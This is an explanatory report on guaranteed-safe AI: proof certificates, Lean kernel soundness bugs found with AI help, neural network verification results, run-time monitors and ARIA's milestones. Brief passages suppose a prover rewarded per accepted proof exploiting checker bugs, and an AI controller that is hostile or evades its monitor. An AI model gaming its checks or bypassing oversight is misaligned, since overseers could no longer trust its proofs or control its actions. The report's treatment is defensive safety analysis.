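A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer. Suppose a clinic has a list of pairs of medicines that must not share a room, and asks whether two rooms are enough. If the answer is yes, the algorithm returns a room for each medicine. If the answer is no, it returns a ring of an odd number of medicines, each conflicting with the next. Alternating the two rooms around such a ring always puts two neighbours in the same room. The checker only has to count the medicines in the ring and look up each neighbouring pair on the list, so it can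 be far simpler than the algorithm.

The automatic solvers behind languages such as Dafny can work in the same way. They are called SMT solvers, and they decide whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. For the air in the vaccine store, let T be the deviation from 5 °C now, T′ the deviation an hour later and d the outside influence. An engineer asks whether these can all hold:

- T ≤ 2.7
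- d ≤ 1.2
- T′ = 0.55T + d
- T′ > 2.7

A solver could just answer no, but a better one also supplies the multipliers 0.55 and 1. The checker multiplies the first line by 0.55, adds the second, and gets T′ ≤ 2.685, which contradicts the last line.

ARIA wants its tools to accept two existing formats for such certificates, Alethe and LFSC. An Alethe proof is a list of steps, each naming a rule and the earlier steps it uses. The format has a fixed set of rules, and its arithmetic steps can include the multipliers. LFSC lets a solver's developers define the rules in a separate file, along with small programs that the checker runs to test whether a rule applies. One LFSC checker can therefore work with many solvers, but the rule file becomes part of the trust base. In either format, if a solver leaves out details, the checker has to search for them, which makes the checker slower and more complicated.

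### Small kernels and second opinions

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, the proof checker is a small core program called the *kernel*. If the kernel is correct, errors in the editor or the automatic proof tools can't make a false theorem pass.

Anyone can write another kernel and run the same proof through it. Disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone (slides from Lean, 2026). The Lean Kernel Arena runs more than 30 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In late November 2026 the fastest, nano-lean, classified all 247 correctly and checked Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, 32 times faster than the official kernel. That speed would reduce the 234 processors to eight. But the test proofs are public and mostly target known kinds of error, so a checker with a perfect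 score could still make errors of a new kind.

For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's developers recommend Comparator. It builds the proof in a sandbox, which limits what the proof's code can do to the computer, and checks that the result proves the intended statement. It can also check the proof with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. According to Comparator's documentation, users still have to trust other software. The sandbox has a vulnerability that needs a workaround until Linux 7.1, and anyone who downloads a ready-made copy of Mathlib has to trust that nobody has altered its definitions.

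### Errors that AI found in Lean

Between July and September 2026, people working with AI found at least five ways to make Lean accept a proof of a false statement.

Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026). Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the error behind it got past even Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found and reported the other three with the help of the company's internal models, and Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) describe them.

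| Fixed in | Error | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel accepted certain definitions containing variables that nothing had introduced | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel skipped some arguments when it checked complicated data types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | The kernel's stored results from earlier comparisons could change the result of a new one | nanoda |
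| 4.34.0, 14 September | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't tell whether something was a proposition | Probably lean4lean, another kernel; nanoda had the same error |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | A counter in the code that manages Lean's memory overflowed | Any kernel that doesn't run on that code |

In between, Lean's version 4.33.0 (2026) fixed a further kernel error that Comparator would have missed without a second kernel.

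The false Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, through an unrelated bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes a post-mortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. He concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. The developers issued a fix within an hour of the report. De Moura's conclusion is reasonable for that case, but one of the September errors was in both kernels. Two kernels can fail together if their developers make the same mistake.

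Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The flaw was in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, and Lean 4.34.0 corrected a mismatch between the function's logical definition and the code that runs. In kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026), automated tests that fed malformed files to a verified zip library found a memory error in Lean's runtime. A crafted 156-byte file was enough to trigger it.

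Most of the kernel errors require deliberately constructed input, so an honest prover is unlikely to trigger them. But the case for guaranteed-safe AI rests on not having to trust the prover. A prover rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to exploit such errors, and AI models have now found some. Users with safety-critical applications should therefore check each proof with several kernels written by different people, and recheck old proofs whenever a kernel error is found.

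A stronger remedy is a *verified checker*, which has been proved correct. Its developers write down what counts as a valid proof, then prove that the program accepts nothing else. This correctness proof would fail if the program lacked a necessary check, like the one missing in the Collatz case. For SAT solvers, which handle purely logical formulas, a checker called cake_lpr has a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. A proof about source code alone would have missed the overflowing memory counter. A checker for Lean is harder to verify because Lean's rules are much richer. Lean4lean's developers want to verify their checker, but they had copied the official kernel's treatment of complicated data types, including the July error. People who use a verified checker must still trust the hardware, the written rules and whatever program checked the checker's proof.

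### A store that accepts only proved facts

ARIA wants to build proof checking into the database that holds the agents' models, specifications and proofs. An agent would submit a theorem with its proof, and the database would save the theorem only if the checker accepted the proof. Other agents could then use the theorem without rechecking its proof.

Suppose the database holds the vaccine store's model, with its limits of 55% and 1.2 °C, and a theorem that air within 3 °C of the target stays within 3 °C. An agent proposes switching to the cheaper compressor, which leaves up to 58% of a deviation instead of 55%. The database looks up what depends on that figure and rechecks only the theorem about the air, not the facts about the door and the vials. The change passes because 58% of 3 °C plus 1.2 °C is 2.94 °C, which is within the 3 °C limit.

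Each agent would work on its own copy of the database and sync changes later, so that no agent has to wait for a central server. But if another agent has meanwhile relaxed the door alarm, raising the outside influences to 1.3 °C, the merged model breaks the limit even though both agents had valid proofs.

One way to handle this is to save theorems with their conditions attached. The theorem "If at most 58% remains and outside influences add at most 1.2 °C, the air stays within 3 °C" holds whatever anyone changes. After a merge, the database only has to compare the current figures with the conditions, which is much quicker than checking a long proof. Here 1.3 exceeds 1.2, so the database would flag that a new proof is needed.

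ARIA also wants the database to keep failed attempts and learned certificates. If a certificate fails, the database would store the counterexample so the next search can use it. The checker would run close to the AI model and on many processors, because an agent that tries thousands of steps needs each one checked quickly.

In May 2026, ARIA still presented the complete database as a list of design aims, though some of its parts exist separately as released software. Automerge, an open-source library from Ink & Switch that ARIA lists among its influences, merges copies that people have edited independently, but it doesn't prove anything about the result. CatColab uses it. Lean's build tool, Lake, reuses results for files that haven't changed. Since version 4.33.0 it has also packed identical results into identical archives, so a shared cache needs to store them only once. But Lake works with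 whole files, while ARIA wants to recheck individual facts.

Reusing results also makes a checker less trustworthy. One of the September errors in Lean came from the kernel's store of earlier comparisons, which existed to save time. A database that skips most checks will rely heavily on its record of what depends on what, so any audit should include that record.

### Bounding a neural network

If a neural network controls the vaccine store, the verifier may have to prove something about the network itself. Suppose a tiny network sets the power of a unit that can both heat and cool. Its input x is the scaled deviation from 5 °C, between −1 and 1. It has two neurons and one output y, in kilowatts:

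h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The unit has a fuse, so y must never exceed 1.5. Testing can try only some of the possible inputs. *Bound propagation* instead sends the whole range of inputs through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that y stays within 1.5, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which can't happen.

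Verifiers get tighter bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never above the line (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1 and the requirement holds.

In larger networks, straight-line bounds are often too loose. *Branch-and-bound* then splits the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases meet the requirement, so even the simple ranges are now enough. But every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases, although a good verifier skips most of them by dropping each case as soon as its bound is tight enough.

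### The 2026 competition

Verifiers for neural networks compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The main track had 467 networks and 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. A tool could settle a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of the results:

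| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state, in two to six dimensions | 12 of 12 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | Changes in demand don't push the prediction far outside the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
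| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image don't alter its label | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image don't alter its label | 123 or 200 of 200 |

The last row has two figures because a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The lower figure is safer to rely on because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. The proposers of this benchmark had also removed most cases with counterexamples, so a faulty tool could claim success on it without anyone noticing.

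In 2024, ARIA aimed to reason about networks with 10⁸ parameters, and VGG-16 is slightly larger than that. But Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, and the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers. Specifying the properties to check is even harder. A specification for the image classifier can list the permitted pixel changes, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot's answer will help someone cause harm.

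Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023 that the best methods had progressed from verifying a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but they didn't say which properties had been verified. Several large image classifiers from the 2022 competition were still in use in 2026, and each proof about them covers only one image. A typical proof shows that tiny changes in brightness don't change the label of a particular photograph. The proofs about collision avoidance cover whole ranges of flight conditions, which is closer to a safety specification, but those networks have only 300 neurons each. Some of the collision-avoidance problems took days or never finished in the original experiments, while in 2026 three tools settled every one within about two minutes.

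The competition's verifiers are less trustworthy than proof kernels. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply a certificate. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal. For now, the organisers usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample, or if they built the problem around a known answer. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had Claude write it in two months.

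Rounding causes some of the uncertainty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. In 2026, the input of a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly. For a safety-critical network, the proof should cover the rounded arithmetic of the actual hardware.

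### Checking one action at a time

A proof made in advance has to cover everything a controller might do. When that takes too much work, engineers can check each action just before it happens, which they call *run-time verification*. ARIA describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers all three together.

In the vaccine store, the main controller could be a large AI model and the backup an ordinary thermostat. With the original limits of 55% and 1.2 °C, the thermostat can keep the air in range if it starts anywhere between 2 and 8 °C, since 55% of 3 °C, plus 1.2 °C, is 2.85 °C, which is less than 3 °C. The monitor allows an action only if the air is sure to be in range an hour later, so that the thermostat could still take over then.

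Suppose the AI tries to save electricity by switching off the cooling for an hour. The air would warm by 1.5 °C, plus up to 1.2 °C from outside influences. If the air is at 5 °C, it can reach 7.7 °C at most, so the monitor allows the action. If it is at 6 °C, it could reach 8.7 °C, so the monitor blocks the action and the thermostat takes over, which keeps the air below 6.8 °C.

The proof covers only the monitor and the thermostat. The monitor needs the AI's actual command but doesn't have to analyse the network that produced it, so the AI could have a trillion parameters. The store's temperature stays in range even if the AI is incompetent or hostile, as long as the world model is right, the thermometer works and the AI can't bypass the monitor.

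The main drawback of this method is that it doesn't assure that the AI will be useful. A health authority can know in advance that the vaccine is safe, but not how often the thermostat will take over or how much electricity the AI will save. A cautious monitor with a crude world model might block nearly everything. The check also has to finish before the action is due, which is easy with an hour to spare and much harder for a power grid that has to react in milliseconds.

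Random disturbances without a hard limit make the monitor's task harder. If the chance of leaving the range must stay below 1 in 10,000 a day, the average chance per hour can be only about 4 in a million. The monitor then has to bound the risk of every action it allows and the risk that remains if the thermostat takes over afterwards.

The method also requires a safe backup, and some tasks have none. A thermostat can correct a warm room, but nothing can recall a message an AI has sent or a dangerous design it has published. The monitor has to check all the consequences of such actions before allowing them, which requires a much larger world model than the store's.

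## Which milestones have been met

The people behind guaranteed-safe AI wrote down many of their plans, often with dates, so anyone can compare those plans with what exists in December 2026. A team can describe almost any activity as progress, so the comparison needs a standard.

Suppose a team says it has built a safe AI controller for the vaccine store. It could publish the model and the proof so that others can check them. It could state an exact guarantee, such as a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per day that the temperature leaves the allowed range, under listed assumptions about the weather and the staff. It could beat a baseline, perhaps by using less electricity than the old thermostat at the same risk. A health authority that had no part in the project could start using the controller.

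The evidence needed to show that a milestone has been met depends on what the team promised. A modelling tool should be public and have outside users, but it doesn't have to produce a proof. A controller that is supposed to outperform others needs both a guarantee and a comparison with them. Grants, interviews and workshops are useful, but they meet a milestone only if the team promised them.

In the table, "met" means all the evidence a commitment requires is public, and "partly met" means some of it is. "Not met" means the evidence is missing, though the work may exist. "Dropped" means the funder cancelled or replaced the commitment. The first four rows come from the 2023 roadmap and the rest from ARIA.

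| Commitment | Due | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: a framework for combining models, AI-written models, a toy world, a smart grid | Third quarter of 2023 | A theory for joining contracts; AI drafts that run but are often wrong; no public toy world | Partly met, years late |
| Stage 2: projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Companies work on formal proofs, but for their own reasons | Not met |
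| Stage 3: a joint commitment by AI companies | 2024–25, or 2028 at the latest | No agreement | Not met |
| Stage 4: an international consortium | 2029 | ARIA no longer relies on international consensus | Not yet due |
| A full definition of the common language | September 2026 | Still an "intended output" on 24 September | Not met |
| A modelling tool for experts who are not mathematicians | Autumn 2027 | CatColab is public, but can't yet do everything ARIA promised | Partly met |
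| An open-source toolkit | End of 2027 | Separate parts are public; the complete database was still a design in May | Partly met |
| First-phase application projects | From late 2024 | Interviews and models from the supply-chain team | Partly met |
| A machine-learning organisation | Early 2026 | ARIA cancelled the award | Dropped |
| A learned controller with verified bounds that beats uncertified ones | End of 2027 | Cancelled along with the machine-learning award | Dropped |
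| A gatekeeper in production use in a physical system | End of 2027 | ARIA cancelled the second applications call | Dropped |
| A verified firewall | No date | Similar targets in the cybersecurity call | Not met |
| Verified security components that withstand expert attack | Every eight weeks from September 2026 | ARIA has not named the teams | Not met |

None of the thirteen milestones has been fully met, though several have final dates in 2027 or later. The three that ARIA dropped provide little evidence about what is possible, because nobody got far enough to fail. The machine-learning track, for instance, ended after its preparatory phase, in which ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals. The winner would then have reported against technical milestones, which applicants were to propose and ARIA planned to settle only at the start of the project.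 The learned controller therefore never had a public target, such as a particular power grid and a particular level of risk.

### The 2023 roadmap

About two years after the roadmap appeared, one of the two people who published it reviewed its progress, describing the review as an informal personal opinion. The reviewer judged the non-technical side to be on track and the technical side to be behind. Dalrymple had won $74m over four years from ARIA. In the reviewer's view, this took him straight to stage 3 and left him to do stages 1 and 2 within the programme.

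The reviewer's technical complaint was that nobody had published the toy world based on *Super Mario*. The reviewer argued that somebody should have built it by then if it was as simple as the roadmap implied, and that people needed to know if it was harder. The reviewer still admired the plan but thought it would probably come too late.

The favourable half of this verdict was generous even at the time. Stage 3 called for AI companies to commit money together. ARIA's funding doesn't show that they are ready to, because ARIA is a government agency and mostly pays university researchers to develop the theory. The reviewer also wrote that international coordination had turned out to be an even bigger obstacle than expected. ARIA has since reached a similar conclusion, and stage 3 now looks further away than when the review came out.

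ARIA has also funded six teams to study other non-technical questions, in law, governance and public deliberation. One team studies how to combine different people's preferences about safety, and another studies how to verify an AI system without revealing private information. Both could help with specifications, but neither makes progress toward a joint commitment by AI companies.

The unfavourable half of the reviewer's verdict is also out of date, at least for software. The reviewer hoped that people would soon try the latest AI models on the plan's technical problems, and AI agents have since verified the xv6 operating system kernel, using a model of the processor and a precise specification. This is a more serious prototype than a video game, but it doesn't include probabilities or a learned controller, which an infra-Bayesian *Super Mario* was meant to try out.

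ARIA later invited small prototypes of its gatekeeper in video games, such as those for the Atari console. Even this is hard, as shown by the inaccurate AI-written copy of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### The modelling tool and the toolkit

CatColab meets the easier half of ARIA's promise of a tool for experts who are not mathematicians. It is public, and users can build large models from smaller ones. But ARIA also promised that experts could write safety specifications in the tool. CatColab has no announced support for contracts or probability limits, so a refrigeration engineer could perhaps draw a model of the vaccine store but not specify how safe it has to be.

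The examples in CatColab's release announcements also come from the institute that develops it. It would be better evidence if a few engineers or epidemiologists built models of their own systems and revised them as new measurements arrived, without help from a category theorist. The number of people who try this and give up would be just as informative.

The rest of the toolkit is harder to judge from outside. ARIA makes work from the tooling track open source or permissively licensed by default, which is a good policy because anyone can then test the results. For the platform and its interfaces, ARIA planned to spend £14.2m on three to six teams over 27 to 30 months, and to decide after the first 12 months whether to continue. If the teams are to finish by the end of 2027, that decision was due in 2026. Outsiders could learn more about the platform's condition from a published account of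 the decision than from a list of planned features.

The common language may be the most worrying item, since the platform is supposed to implement it. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, and by September 2026 it listed 15 as active and seven as closed, which could mean that a team finished or that it stopped early. ARIA wants all this work to end in one dissertation-length definition, but the teams started from quite different mathematics. One studies Petri nets, another treats world models as "event structures", and a third project is titled "Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI". Each may be good research, but somebody still has to choose between them or combine them, which is a different job from proving theorems about one's own approach.

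Software development could continue even if the definition were late, and CatColab's developers have released several versions without it. But the tools could diverge from the theory, and a proof made in one tool could mean something slightly different in another.

### The application projects

ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4m for the first phase of the applications track, which was to fund ten teams starting in November or December 2024. It wanted both product developers and organisations that might use the products, in areas where AI was too unreliable to deploy at scale. A second phase worth £8.4m was to follow about a year later. The gatekeeper in these projects could either support people's decisions or safeguard an autonomous AI system.

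The intended areas included energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunication networks and supply chains. ARIA's programme page describes the results of one team, Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management (SAILS), led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH.

| Area | What the gatekeeper was meant to improve | Results on ARIA's programme page |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical supply chains | Getting more drugs delivered on time at lower cost | More than 80 interviews, a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and a list of promising applications |
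| Energy networks | The running of the network | None |
| Clinical trials | The design of trials | None |
| Telecommunications | The running of the network | None |

Teams in the other areas may well have produced reports or models that ARIA's page doesn't mention. But a milestone counts as met only if people outside the programme, such as regulators, can examine the evidence, and there is none on the page about whether gatekeepers work in hospitals or power grids.

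SAILS met the first phase's requirements, and ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

That is still far from a safety guarantee. ARIA's summary mentions no specification that a SAILS system provably meets, no limit on the probability of harm and no comparison with existing software. A later phase was to fund that work, but it never started. In 2026 ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few first-phase teams that had made exceptional progress, but it did not name them.

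The cancelled commitments include the most important test of the whole approach, a gatekeeper that controls something physical and that an organisation relies on. Nobody has shown that such a gatekeeper fails, but the programme now has no funded route to one before the end of 2027 unless ARIA opens another call, a possibility it has left open for 2027.

### The precedent from HACMS

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme completed a cybersecurity milestone before guaranteed-safe AI had a name. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it, and Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the work.

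The programme employed a red team of experts to break into the vehicles. At the start, the red team could take over an ordinary quadcopter remotely. The builders then spent about 18 months replacing its critical software with code designed to rule out common kinds of error. The red team had six weeks with the new version and its source code, and found no way to take control.

In a later test, the attackers began with full control of the Linux system that handled the quadcopter's camera, and tried to reach the flight controls from there. They couldn't, because the verified kernel seL4 kept the two separate. Verified components such as seL4 also held up on other vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

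This is strong evidence by the standard used here. The builders stated what they had proved, independent experts attacked the result with more information than a real attacker would normally have, and an unprotected quadcopter served as a comparison. The second test is more impressive because it allowed for some of the onboard software being untrustworthy. Engineers had to verify only the isolation around the camera's Linux system, not the Linux system itself.

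However, the guarantee covered only the software's isolation and certain kinds of programming error. It did not cover bad flying, a jammed radio or a broken rotor, and the helicopter had no learned controller. Specialists also did the verification with far less help from AI than they would have today. HACMS therefore shows that proofs can stop skilled attackers on a real machine, but it did not address the harder claims of guaranteed-safe AI, about physical harm and untrusted AI systems.

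### The 2026 cybersecurity call

ARIA is trying to repeat this success faster and on more systems through a £20m funding call with two tracks. In the first, ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5m each to build security-critical software and prove its main security properties. In the second, one independent red team would receive £2–3m to attack everything the blue teams build. No organisation can take part in both tracks.

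ARIA chose sensible conditions. Proposals must make AI central to the work, because the call is meant to test how much AI changes what a small team can verify. Teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, and ARIA may reassign the commercial rights if a team has taken no steps towards using its software within a year of finishing. ARIA's criteria for success include how realistic the assumed attacker is, how clear it is what remains unproved, how well the result performs under attack and how likely somebody is to adopt it.

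Two of the example targets show how this would work. The first is the *control plane* of a network built on WireGuard, software that encrypts connections between devices over the internet. The control plane is the program that decides which devices may connect and sends them the keys. The specification is that only authorised devices can learn about and reach a given machine, even when devices join, change keys or lose access. This must hold even if an attacker already controls one legitimate device. Researchers have previously verified WireGuard's handshake, which sets up a connection, but not the control plane. The proof would assume that WireGuard itself is secure and that whoever issues the devices' identities can be trusted.

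The second target is the part of an SSH server that faces the internet. Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines, so one bug in it can expose millions of them. The attacker has no password but can send the server any bytes. A team could begin with the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in, and end with a complete replacement for existing servers.

The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed in 2025 is a similar project. It would protect systems such as power grids and air traffic control, which once sent data over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. ARIA's interview presents it as his leading idea, so it was never a firm promise. The 2026 call is for verified components at network boundaries that operators can add to old systems without redesigning them, which is close to what he described. A finished WireGuard control plane would probably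 serve the proposal's purpose, but neither it nor the firewall is public yet.

ARIA planned to tell applicants the result by 31 July 2026 and to start work on 1 September. On that schedule, the first eight-week cycle would have ended in late October, and at least one verified component and one report on the attempts to break it should now exist. In early December, ARIA still said on its funding page that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months. It also kept the call open to further blue teams, with a cut-off on 31 October and more rounds to follow. It expects to make only a few awards this way and may make none in a given round.

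Because of the delay in naming teams, the call has so far produced no evidence either way. The delay is not alarming in itself, since contracts take time.

When results come, a report that the red team found no flaws will be weaker evidence than the same finding from HACMS. ARIA's red team can watch the blue teams build for six weeks, but then has one week to attack, possibly with three to five systems to cover at once. The HACMS attackers had six weeks for one quadcopter. AI may make up the difference by letting attackers work much faster. The best check would be to keep attacking earlier components in later cycles, with newer AI models, and to publish how long each component lasts. ARIA already wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an outside record.

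### What general AI progress achieved

Many of the impressive results of 2026 came from outside the guaranteed-safe AI community. In November, Google DeepMind presented a formal proof about the encryption protocol of the messaging service Signal. Its system, AlphaProof Code, used agents based on Gemini models. The work runs to six million lines of Lean, according to *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026), more than four times as many as the xv6 agents wrote in Rocq. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the work as cooperation between people and AI.

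Ganglani adds that the proof does not show that Signal has no bugs. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and an app can follow secure rules and still leak messages through a fault elsewhere.

Even so, this is close to what ARIA hoped to see. Its 2026 thesis lists cryptographic libraries and protocols first among possible applications, and Dalrymple had named a cryptographic protocol as a good example for the toolkit. An AI company achieved this before ARIA had announced its first blue team, which supports Dalrymple's prediction that companies would develop much of the proving ability without public money. It also makes ARIA's future results harder to interpret, because if a blue team verifies an SSH server in 2027, its success may be due mostly to the AI model it used.

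Conventional verification has also progressed. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, reported in August that it had proved confidentiality for the kernel on 64-bit Arm processors, meaning that a program running on seL4 can't learn information it has no permission to see. In 2024 Proofcraft had proved that the kernel's code meets its specification, and in 2025 that programs can't tamper with each other without permission. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre paid for continued work on the proofs. Together, the three results mean that a compromised program can't compromise a critical one, provided that the listed assumptions hold. Few results in this field have a clearer guarantee, and this one took years of specialist work on a single kernel.

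| Result | Who produced it | Contribution of the guaranteed-safe AI community |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about Signal's protocol | Google DeepMind | None that Ganglani or Ferreira mentions |
| Security proofs for seL4 on Arm | Proofcraft, with government support | None that Proofcraft mentions |
| CatColab | Topos Institute | Part of ARIA's programme |
| Theory for joining contracts | Capucci and Myers | ARIA helped fund it |
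| Supply-chain interviews and models | SAILS | ARIA funded it |

The community's own results are mostly about models, the connections between them and what users need. These results are less spectacular than a proof of six million lines, but they might not exist without ARIA's money, because AI companies have less reason to work on them.

ARIA has helped research on certificates for probability bounds grow, but it did not start that research. It funds projects led by Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, two of the leading researchers on learned certificates. Abate and Giacobbe published a method for training neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions in 2021, about three years before the programme began.

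The programme could still earn more of the credit for general AI progress if, as Dalrymple hopes, companies train their models on its open-source tools. This would be easy to recognise, because a company would say it had used the toolkit in training, and its next model would be better at tasks the toolkit supports than at similar tasks it doesn't support. One supported task is proving a limit on the risk that a vaccine store gets too warm.

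## Which part holds up the rest

AI now finds formal proofs far faster than people can validate models or agree on specifications. How much this speed helps guaranteed-safe AI depends on which part of the agenda was holding it back. Since 2023, supporters and critics have named at least five different parts, partly because they have different systems in mind.

A *bottleneck* is the part whose improvement would most increase what a team can guarantee, either by strengthening the guarantee for one system or by making useful guarantees possible for more systems. A team can look for it by imagining a perfect version of each part in turn and judging which would help most. Engineers can partly run this test in a simulator, where the world model is perfect by definition because the simulator is itself the world being modeled. If a team still can't prove anything useful about its controller there,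 a better world model won't solve its problem.

### Why the most laborious part may not be the bottleneck

In a hypothetical project that needs 100 working days, finding proofs takes 60, drafting the model and specification takes 15, and testing the model, auditing the specification and getting approval take the other 25. If AI finds proofs 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6, but the other 40 remain. The project then takes 40.6 days, which is only about 2.5 times faster. Another hundredfold speedup in finding proofs would save about 0.6 days, while cutting the time for testing, auditing and approval by a fifth would save five.

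The result depends heavily on the share of the work that proofs took originally:

| Share of effort spent on proofs | Days left of 100 when proofs become 100 times cheaper | How much cheaper the project becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.2 | 1.2 times |
| 60% | 40.6 | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 5.95 | 17 times |

In the last row, a team could verify 17 systems with the resources that one used to require. Proof labour could therefore be a bottleneck where the model and the specification require few resources.

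Saving labour also doesn't by itself strengthen a guarantee. In the vaccine store, the proof leaves a daily risk of about 1.6 in 10 billion, but the possibility that the model is wrong leaves a risk of about 2%, so a tighter proof would barely reduce the total risk. A part can be the bottleneck even if nobody works on it. For example, few teams spend months formalising what counts as harmful advice, because they don't know how to begin.

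### Five candidates

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie wrote that the main bottleneck appeared to be the modelling language. They argued that it has to come first, because until somebody can join a model of the weather to a model of the grid, nobody can state a property that involves both, let alone prove it. They also worried that experts would struggle to check models in such an abstract framework. By Vanessa Kosoy's count, only three people fully understood infra-Bayesianism, which the framework was meant to include. The case for the language as the bottleneck is now weaker for software, where AI agents have verified an operating system kernel in an existing proof language, but it still applies to systems that mix several kinds of model.

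In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described the labour needed for proofs as a very high burden, and ARIA adds that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. For example, HACL*, a library of verified encryption code, contains 245,000 lines in the verification language F*, from which software generates 135,000 lines of low-level code. Researchers and PhD students wrote the F* code over many years, according to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. In 2016, Microsoft Research began a wider effort to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. Its team was still weighing the successes and failures in *Project Everest* (2025). AI has weakened the argument about proof labour more than any of the others.

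Many critics think the world model is the real obstacle. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program-testing library, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed-safe AI hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers directly and asking why each would or wouldn't occur. Another critic points out that engineers had verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software but had no proof about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and that critic cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

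Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a model can be reliable without being exact. She argues that one could show that a new virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to rule out any pair that might let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is an acceptable loss for the sake of safety. It is a good example of a cautious model, although she says it is beyond current capabilities. It covers only infection, so DNA that codes for a poison would need another test. The list of ways into a cell would also have to be complete.

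Bridges are a better precedent for her side. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with imperfect models and generous safety margins. But unlike a bridge, a capable AI system might look for weaknesses in the engineers' assumptions.

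ARIA's 2026 thesis puts more weight on specifications and the assumptions around them, because a small human team will have to audit more and more of these as AI does the proving. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 paper, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he was "really uncertain where the constraint is", and named both world models and specifications as candidates.

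Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. The argument rests partly on a result that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This result is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because SAT solvers routinely settle large logic problems that are also NP-complete. Guaranteed-safe AI also uses a separate verifier rather than relying on self-verification, and its designers can choose systems that are easy to verify.

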